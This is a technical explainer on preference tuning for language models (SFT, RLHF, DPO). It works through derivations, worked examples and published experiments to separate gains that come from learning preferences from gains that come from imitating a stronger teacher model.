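# Telling preference learning from imitation of a stronger model in post-training gains

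## How preference tuning works and where a stronger model enters

Preference tuning is part of post-training, which turns a language model that can only continue a text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one answer in each pair as better, and train the model to favour answers like the better one. In much open research, the better answer comes from another, stronger model. A model that improves through this training may have learned what makes one answer better than another, come to write more like the stronger model, or both.

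In *Zephyr*, for example, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built Zephyr-7B from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then tuned it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a pool of models, including GPT-4, answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, one pass over the pairs raised the model's score from 6.64 to 7.00. The final version, after three passes, reached 7.34, above the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size. Tunstall and colleagues called preference learning "critical" to these results, with some reason, since the score fell to 6.19 when they trained the model simply to reproduce the best-scored answers. But GPT-4 wrote some of the preferred answers, picked all of them and then graded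 the result. The score would be expected to rise whether the model had learned to tell good answers from bad or had come to sound more like GPT-4.

The student is the model in training. A teacher is another model, usually but not necessarily a stronger one, whose answers go into that training. A judge decides which of two answers is better. An evaluator, which may be a model or a test with fixed answers, scores the student after training.

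### Supervised fine-tuning and reward models

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given answers. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer to learn, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with exactly $y$. The model learns to imitate whoever wrote the answers, whether people or GPT-4. The formula has no term for a worse answer or for how good $y$ is.

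Comparisons supply that missing information and are often cheaper to collect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In its running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5, a small older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source, and the human rater prefers GPT-4's answer. That answer is more accurate, but it is also longer, more cautious and written by a far stronger model, and the label alone does not show which of these differences a student model should learn from.

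To turn such labels into something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, the judge prefers the first answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Liu and colleagues stress that pairs can therefore show only differences in reward, not its level. A reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is typically a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over the labelled pairs.

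In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the student then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the student so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

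The second term penalizes the student for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When a model supplies the labels in place of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

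In the standard recipe, the student writes both answers in a pair after SFT, so no stronger model writes anything at this stage. Practice has moved away from this. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) paired one answer from the student with one from the teacher because they found that this produced better models than pairing two answers from the student.

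The idea that comparisons add something to imitation predates all of these pipelines. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters both by imitation and by learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better than imitation when the data came from a ranking with many levels, such as the quality of summaries, but about equally well when there were only two grades, such as whether a program passes its tests. The experiments mostly measured whether a model could recognise the better text, so they are only indirect evidence about what it writes.

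### Direct preference optimization

Most of the experiments on this question use direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the RLHF objective above. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises it is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

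where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in the student's own probabilities. Write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since tuning started:

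$$\Delta_\theta(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

For a single pair the DPO loss is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset.

Consider a hypothetical pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for Zephyr. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −100. These values are low because answers contain many words, which makes any exact wording very improbable. The table shows the student at the start and in two states it might reach.

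| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Value inside σ | DPO loss | SFT loss on chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 | 120 |
| State A | −115 | −115 | 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 | 0.127 | 115 |
| State B | −125 | −125 | 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2 | 0.127 | 125 |

The DPO loss can fall by the same amount whether the student becomes more or less likely to give the chosen answer. In the second case, the probability of the rejected answer falls by even more. The SFT loss on the chosen answer would fall in the first case and rise in the second. A falling DPO loss alone is therefore not evidence that the student is copying the chosen answers.

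It does not rule out copying either. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each training step pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ up, as SFT on the chosen answer does, and pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ down. A weight multiplies both pushes and shrinks as the student gets the pair right, from 0.5 at the start of the example to 0.12 in either later state. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model. If a strong teacher wrote those answers, this adds an imitation step before the preference step.

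### Six places for a stronger model

A stronger model can write the SFT answers, the chosen answers or the rejected answers. It can also label the pairs, shape the reward model (usually by supplying the labels that developers train it on), and evaluate the finished student. The student can learn much more from the stronger model in some of these roles than in others. An answer gives the student hundreds of words to imitate, whereas a label on a pair provides at most one bit. Having a stronger model write the rejected answers is odd, because DPO pushes the student away from them.

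Most pipelines use a stronger model in several of these places at once. The table compares Zephyr with the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a recipe that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published with all its data and code.

| Place | Zephyr | Tülu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT answers | GPT-3.5 | People and frontier models, with GPT-4o writing many of the new answers |
| Chosen answers | Best-scored of four, from a pool of 17 models | Best-scored of four, from a pool of 22 outside models and, for some prompts, the student |
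| Rejected answers | One of the other three, at random | A lower-scored answer, at random |
| Labels | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Reward model | None | None for DPO |
| Evaluation | GPT-4, plus multiple-choice tests | Mostly tests with fixed answers, plus some that use a model as judge |

Zephyr's pairs come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 instructions gathered from six existing datasets. For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random to answer it, from a pool that ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. Because a judge's scores might track a model family's style instead of the quality of its answers, they included several sizes of the same model family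 so that one style would appear at different levels of quality.

Cui and colleagues fitted a reward model to UltraFeedback's scores and used it to choose among a student's answers and to train a student with PPO. They did not build the dataset for DPO, and Tunstall and colleagues made the pairs later. They took the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the remaining three at random as rejected, partly because always taking the worst would have made the task too easy. With four models drawn from seventeen for each prompt, GPT-4 answers only about one prompt in four, so it cannot have written more than roughly a quarter of Zephyr's chosen answers. The rest came from whichever other model scored highest, which might be a 70-billion-parameter Llama or, when the models drawn were weak, one no better than the student.

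Lambert and colleagues kept this design but updated its components. Their pool includes GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B at the top and Falcon 7B near the bottom. GPT-4o scores the responses on the same four aspects, and the 8B mix contains 271,409 pairs. Preference tuning raised the student's average over twelve benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7. About two fifths of that rise comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a model compares the student's answers with a baseline's.

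They also tried changing only the judge. On 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with the answers held fixed, students trained using five different judges had averages between 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 57.3 (GPT-4o). So the choice among these judges hardly mattered, but all five were strong models, and the test did not include a judge as weak as the student.

Some recipes use no judge and instead label answers by which model wrote them. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes "high-contrast" pairs built this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the original pairing as a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Because the stronger model wrote the chosen answer in every pair, it is harder than in UltraFeedback to tell whether a gain comes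 from preference learning or from imitating the stronger model.

### Why the source of a gain matters

If preference tuning works mainly by passing on a teacher's answers, it should help less as the student approaches the teacher, and it should help the developers of the strongest model very little, because they have no stronger model to copy. *Tülu 3* offers a hint of this. When Lambert and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with their own newer mix, the 8B student gained 1.8 points and the 70B student gained 3.3. They guess that this is because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B student. The new mix also had different prompts and many more pairs, so the cause is uncertain.

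It also matters whether the algorithm or the data gets credit for a gain. A gain reported for a new algorithm may come from the data, and readers who then use the algorithm with other data will be disappointed. The choice of algorithm and settings still matters, since Lambert and colleagues got scores from 46.8 to 57.3 by varying them, starting from one early checkpoint that scored 55.7 and using only UltraFeedback. But Sharma and colleagues argue that the open-source literature has leaned heavily toward crediting the method. In the pipelines they examined, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and a stronger one such as GPT-4 labelled the pairs. They attribute nearly all of the improvement from the second stage to this difference between the models. Zephyr was also built this way, with SFT dialogues from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from GPT-4.

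## What separates imitating a model from learning a preference

A student model's answers may resemble its teacher's whether it improved by imitation or by learning a preference, so we can't tell which happened by examining the trained student alone. We can only distinguish the two by asking what the student would have done with different training data.

A student model that only imitates a teacher learns from the teacher's answers alone, so it learns the same thing if developers keep the chosen answers and replace all the rejected ones. Preference learning depends on how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. New rejected answers can therefore change what the student learns, while replacing both answers with better or worse ones that differ in the same way has no effect.

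Suppose each of a teacher's answers uses bullet points and cites one source. If the rejected answers also use bullet points but cite nothing, a student that imitates the teacher learns to do both, while a student that learns the preference learns only to cite. Now suppose the student already cites two sources per answer. Imitation would reduce that to one, while preference learning could raise it to three, more than any answer in the training pairs contains.

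Real training usually mixes the two. For DPO, at least in an idealised case, one can calculate the mixture.

### Where DPO leads

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived which student minimises the DPO loss, given the distributions the answers come from. For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that a chosen answer is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that a rejected answer is $y$. They assume that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. Their proof sets a derivative of the loss to zero. A shorter derivation uses the odds that one answer beats another, which *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) also uses to describe the DPO optimum.

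Take two particular answers, $a$ and $b$. A pair has $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the other way round with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. When the two meet, the odds that $a$ wins are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

DPO in effect trains the student to forecast the winner, and the log-odds of its forecast are $\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(a)-\Delta_\theta(b)]$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is again the change in an answer's log-probability since tuning started. The loss is lowest when the forecast matches the actual frequency:

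$$\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(a)-\Delta_\theta(b)\big]=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

This holds for all pairs of answers at once if $\Delta_\theta(y)$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$ plus a constant. Undoing the logarithm gives the result of Pan and colleagues:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

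The best student is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled by the ratio of how often the chosen source gives that answer to how often the rejected source does. The log of this ratio takes the place of the reward in the RLHF optimum. It measures how typical an answer is of the chosen source rather than the rejected one, which may or may not track how good the answer is.

For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The student starts with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and writes the rejected answers, so they follow the same distribution. A teacher with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) writes the chosen ones. The ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are 0.2, 1 and 3. With $\beta=1$, multiplying the student's starting probabilities by these ratios gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), exactly the teacher's distribution. With $\beta=0.5$, the ratios are squared,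 so the products are 0.02, 0.3 and 1.8. Dividing by their sum gives about (0.01, 0.14, 0.85), so the student overshoots the teacher's probability of 0.6 on C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| DPO optimum, β = 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
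| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the value used for Zephyr, the optimum gives C more than 99.99% of the time. Actual training stops well short of that. Pan and colleagues, for example, also set $\beta$ to 0.1 but made two passes over their data with a very small learning rate. The formula predicts the direction a student moves in better than it predicts where the student ends up.

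Why the student lands exactly on the teacher at $\beta=1$ is easier to see from an equivalent form that Pan and colleagues give. The same optimal student minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_w)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_l)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term pulls the student toward the source of the chosen answers, the second pushes it away from the source of the rejected ones, and the last holds it near its starting point. If the reference model wrote the rejected answers and $\beta=1$, the last two terms cancel and only the pull toward the teacher remains, which is pure imitation. A smaller $\beta$ leaves some of the push uncancelled, and the student goes past the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same equivalence starting from imitation in *Learning beyond Teacher*. By raising the weight on the reward, they trained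 a student that beat the same-sized teachers it learned from.

### A student better than both sources

In the first example the teacher's distribution was better than the student's, so imitation and preference learning moved the student in the same direction, but this need not happen. Suppose the student starts at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the chosen source is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and the rejected source is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with $\beta=1$. The ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are about 0.86, 1.25 and 1.5. Multiplying the student's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives about (0.21, 0.30, 0.49). To compare quality, suppose A, B and C deserve scores of 1, 2 and 3.

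| | A | B | C | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| Rejected source | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Chosen source | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| After SFT on the chosen answers | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| After DPO | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 2.28 |

The chosen source rarely gives C, and the rejected source gives it even more rarely, so both are worse than the student. DPO still makes the student give C more often, because the chosen source gives it more often than the rejected source does. SFT on the same chosen answers would cut the student's rate of C from 0.40 to 0.15.

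Replacing both sources with much stronger ones, chosen (0.063, 0.276, 0.661) and rejected (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), leaves the ratios the same relative to one another. DPO therefore takes the student to the same (0.21, 0.30, 0.49), while SFT on the chosen answers would now raise C to 0.66. If the teacher in the first example writes the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, every ratio becomes 1 and DPO leaves the student unchanged, whereas SFT would still turn it into the teacher.

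This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits DPO, and that it would be unreasonable to expect a student much better than its chosen samples. Their formula contains no such limit, though it does require coverage, meaning that good answers must appear in the data. They also prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the data. However, the proof treats each answer separately, whereas training a neural network on one answer also shifts the probabilities of similar ones. Whether a student can surpass its chosen answers is therefore an empirical question, which depends on whether the direction from rejected to chosen still leads to better answers outside the range of the data. For example, if C were simply the longest answer, the same arithmetic would produce a student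 wordier than any of the writers of its training data.

A student can even reach the teacher without a single answer from it. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, studied the case where the chosen answers come from the reference model itself and the rejected ones from somewhere else. For a target model $\pi^*$, they found that the rejected answers should come from

$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\,\beta}}$$

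In the first example with $\beta=1$, this source has probabilities of about (0.872, 0.105, 0.023), which makes it much worse than the student. Training the student to prefer its own answers to that source's answers moves it to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the teacher's distribution. SFT on the same chosen answers would change nothing, since the student wrote them. Won and colleagues checked the result on small artificial distributions, where DPO came closer to the target than four rival losses. They assume that every model gives every answer some probability and that the data cover all possible answers, and a rejected source is unlikely to be this precisely tuned in practice. But the example shows why resemblance to a teacher after training is poor evidence of imitation.

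### What the formula leaves out

The independence assumption holds when developers label by source, as in the high-contrast pairs of *Olmo 3*, because two models answer the same prompt separately and the stronger model's answer is always chosen. It fails for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored several answers together. A mediocre answer is chosen there only when the others are no better, so the chosen answer carries information about the rejected one.

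Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed the other common arrangement, in which one source writes both answers and a judge then labels them. The DPO optimum depends on how often the source gives each answer unless the judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and more data will not remove this dependence. Preferences do not fit if, for example, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chen and colleagues think real preferences almost never fit. So changing which model writes the candidates can change the student even if the judge and its preferences stay the same, and an experimenter could easily mistake that change for imitation.

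Pan and colleagues correctly say that their formula holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but this is less general than it sounds. The derivation shows that independent draws force the winning odds into the Bradley-Terry form, with the log ratio as the hidden reward.

A finite dataset causes a different problem. Most prompts have one pair, so the chosen answer never appears as a rejected one and its ratio is infinite. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a student that assigns probability 0.1 to the chosen answer and 0 to the rejected one. This student minimises the DPO loss just as well as one that always gives the chosen answer. The loss does not constrain the remaining 0.9, which may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Where that probability goes in practice depends on how the network generalises and when training stops.

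DPO also measures progress relative to the student's starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proved that DPO and RLHF agree only if the best model under the RLHF objective itself prefers the answers that people prefer. Otherwise the DPO loss can fall while the student still favours the wrong answer. In the earlier hypothetical pair, the chosen answer started at a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one at −100. If training moves them to −119 and −104, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, yet the student remains millions of times more likely to give the rejected answer. We would expect this from a method that learns a direction, but it means the word "preference" can mislead, because a student can learn a preference from the data without acting on it.

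### Rejected answers that keep up with the student

Pan and colleagues also considered a form of online DPO that keeps the chosen answers fixed but samples new rejected ones from the student as it trains. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that this is close to SFT on the chosen answers.

The argument begins with the two pushes in the DPO gradient and the weight that multiplies them, which starts at one half. Suppose for a moment that the weight stayed there. The average push on the rejected answers would then be

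$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

In words, pushing down answers in proportion to how often the student already gives them has no net effect, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Only the upward push on the chosen answers survives, and that is the SFT gradient. The weight does in fact change with the student's rewards. Expanding it to first order adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

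$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

This again requires independent draws and a small $\beta$. Pan and colleagues note that practitioners often use values between 0.03 and 0.1. But the first-order approximation is accurate only when $\beta$ times the change in log-probability is small, and for long answers that product can be large even when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the first section's example the product reached 2, where the true weight is 0.12 and the approximation gives 0. The approximation also omits a correction of the same order in $\beta$ as the drift penalty it keeps, so the SFT term is the more dependable part of the result.

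At first sight this contradicts the overshoot in the first example. With a small $\beta$, the formula for the optimum sends the student far past its teacher, while Theorem 4.5 says it approximately imitates. The rejected answers explain the difference. When they stay fixed, the contrast with the chosen answers never goes away, and the student keeps moving along it. When they come from the current student, the contrast shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. Setting $\pi_l=\pi_\theta$ in the formula for the optimum and solving for the student gives the point where training comes to rest:

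$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_w(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is a blend of the teacher and the reference model, and it cannot overshoot the teacher. In the first example with $\beta=0.1$, the student converges to about (0.12, 0.31, 0.57), slightly short of the teacher. With fixed rejected answers and the same $\beta$, it would have moved toward choosing C more than 99.99% of the time. The loss, the teacher and the chosen answers are the same in both cases.

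Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. A separate reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, drawn from various sources, and they took the best as the chosen answer. They then trained one copy of the model with online DPO and gave another only further SFT on the chosen answers. The table gives their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

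| Test | Before | Continued SFT | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation, model as judge) | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 |

SFT alone achieved 93% of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. On a second set of 4,603 prompts, from Open Assistant 2, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were 18.7 and 19.0. This is good evidence that most of the improvement in this arrangement comes from imitating the chosen answers.

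It is weaker evidence that the preference comparisons contributed nothing. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across the two prompt sets, usually by less than a point. The scores are averages of three runs, and Pan and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the difference could be noise or a small real contribution from the preference comparisons. The SFT run also had twice the peak learning rate. Finally, the experiment compared only scores, and two models can get the same score with different answers.

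The result applies when the rejected answers are sampled from the student as it trains, so it also doesn't cover DPO in general. Zephyr and Tülu 3, for example, fixed their pairs before the preference stage began.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose that the student writes both answers and the teacher only labels them. The student never sees a word the teacher wrote, so this looks like preference learning and nothing else. But labels can carry a model's whole distribution. *Dr. SoW* (2024) concerns labels computed from two models' probabilities, where the preferred answer is the one with the higher ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's. If the labels followed that ratio in Bradley-Terry fashion, the DPO optimum would be

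$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{strong}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

That is exactly the optimum when the strong model writes the chosen answers and the weak model writes the rejected ones. If the weak model is also the reference model and $\beta=1$, the student becomes the strong model. Real labels transmit less because they record only which answer won, not by how much, and because the student can only learn about answers it sometimes writes.

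Some experimental evidence suggests that scores alone can pass on a model's habits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list, and the student learned only from those scores. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student's preference shifted detectably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical shift, 0.035 on their scale, changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer with judges from a different model family.

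The score in that experiment was the probability that the judge would have written the list itself, so the judge was rewarding resemblance to its own output. By contrast, two judges that rate helpfulness and rank every pair of answers identically will train the same student, even if they write very differently. That is preference learning by the counterfactual test. When a teacher only labels, the question is whether its labels would change if its way of writing changed but its view of quality did not.

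Light editing raises the opposite difficulty, since the teacher writes part of the chosen answer. Suppose the student makes an arithmetic error and the teacher corrects one number. The original is the rejected answer and the corrected version is the chosen one. In the DPO loss, the words before the correction have the same probability in both answers and cancel out, so the training signal comes from the correction and whatever follows it. Although one could call this imitation of a very small amount of text, it is mostly preference learning, because if the student had got the number right, the two answers would have been identical and DPO would have had nothing to learn from, whereas SFT would have trained on the answer anyway. This holds only if the teacher leaves the style alone. If it also adds a friendly opening to every answer it corrects, that opening becomes part of the preference.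 Pan and colleagues' formula doesn't help here, because each chosen answer is a revision of the rejected one and the two are far from independent.

The same teacher can also write both the preferred and the rejected answer in full. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained small agents that work inside a harness, software that tracks an agent's surroundings and warns it when it repeats itself. They asked one teacher for its next action twice, with and without the harness's information, and trained the student to prefer the informed action. They show that the best score for an action is the log of the ratio of its probabilities in the two conditions, plus a constant. Imitating the informed teacher cannot recover this ratio, because the training data don't include what the teacher would have done without the information.

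On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a student that imitated the informed teacher's full responses succeeded 43.5% of the time. Adding the preference comparison, along with a filter that removed preferred actions contradicting the harness's records, raised this to 57.4%. The comparison clearly contributed something that imitating the same teacher did not, although the filter may account for some of the gain. The comparison also worked better when it covered only the actions. Comparing whole responses added differences in the teacher's reasoning to the signal, which can also happen when a teacher edits too freely.

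Finally, a loss designed for preferences can be used for imitation alone. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a scoring model with the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the student to score higher. GPT-5-Chat's answer always counted as the winner over the student's, and no one judged which was better. By the derivation given earlier for DPO, a perfect scoring model would return the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, so the student scores well by becoming hard to tell apart from the teacher. If the teacher were worse than the student, the same procedure would make the student worse.

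The name of the loss does not establish whether a model learned a preference or imitated a stronger model. Chi and colleagues call their method distillation, a name unlikely to mislead anyone. But DPO on teacher-written chosen answers and freshly sampled student answers does nearly the same thing and is called preference optimization. Won and colleagues also use DPO, but without any teacher's answers. To find out which kind of learning took place, one has to know who wrote each answer and what decided the labels, and then change one of these while holding the rest of the training fixed.

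## What a comparison must hold fixed

To separate imitation from preference learning, a study needs at least six versions of one student model. They should start from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and tests, and differ only in their training.

| Version of the student | Compare with | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | | The starting level |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | Untouched student | What imitation alone achieves |
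| Preference tuning, teacher's answers as chosen | SFT on the same answers | What the rejected answers add |
| Preference tuning without a teacher | Untouched student | What comparisons achieve with nothing better to copy |
| Preference tuning, labels reversed | Same pairs, original labels | Whether it matters which answer is marked as better |
| Preference tuning, no quality gap | Pairs with a gap | Whether one answer has to be better at all |

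Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran most of these controls in a small experiment where quality meant only the number of bold headings in an answer. In separate runs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer three headings to two, two to three, and one answer with three headings to another with three. Only the first run raised the number of headings substantially. They also trained the model on the chosen answers alone. Preference runs without a teacher need this control too, because a weaker model can still write some answers worth imitating.

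Reversing the labels rules out causes unrelated to which answer is better, such as extra practice on the prompts. But if the teacher wrote every chosen answer, reversed labels push the student away from both the teacher's style and the better answers, so a fall in the score could reflect either imitation or preference learning. Developers can better separate these explanations by pairing the teacher's weaker answers with equally good ones from another model and marking the teacher's as chosen. If the student's score then rises, the likely cause is imitation of the teacher.

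In preference tuning, replacing a weaker model's chosen answers with GPT-4o's gives the student better answers to imitate, but it also widens the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Either change could raise the score. A cleaner comparison would also improve the rejected answers to keep that gap the same. In Pan and colleagues' idealised formula, DPO gains nothing from having stronger models write the answers if the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities stays the same, so a gain in this comparison would point toward imitation.

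In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) controlled for a related problem by comparing two datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. In one, the chosen answers were GPT-4-turbo's light revisions of answers from the student, Llama 3 8B. In the other, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch. Because the stronger model supplied the chosen answers in both datasets, its involvement alone cannot explain a difference in the results.

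### Dividing a gain between two causes

Even a perfect set of runs may not say how much of a gain came from imitation. The scores below are invented.

| | No preference tuning | Preference tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT on the teacher's answers | 50 | 56 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 58 | 60 |

Imitation and preference tuning together raise the score by 10 points, from 50 to 60. How much of the gain we credit to each depends on which we count first, even though the training is the same. Imitation accounts for 8 points if we count it first (50 to 58), which leaves 2 for preference tuning, but only 4 if we count it last (56 to 60), which leaves 6.

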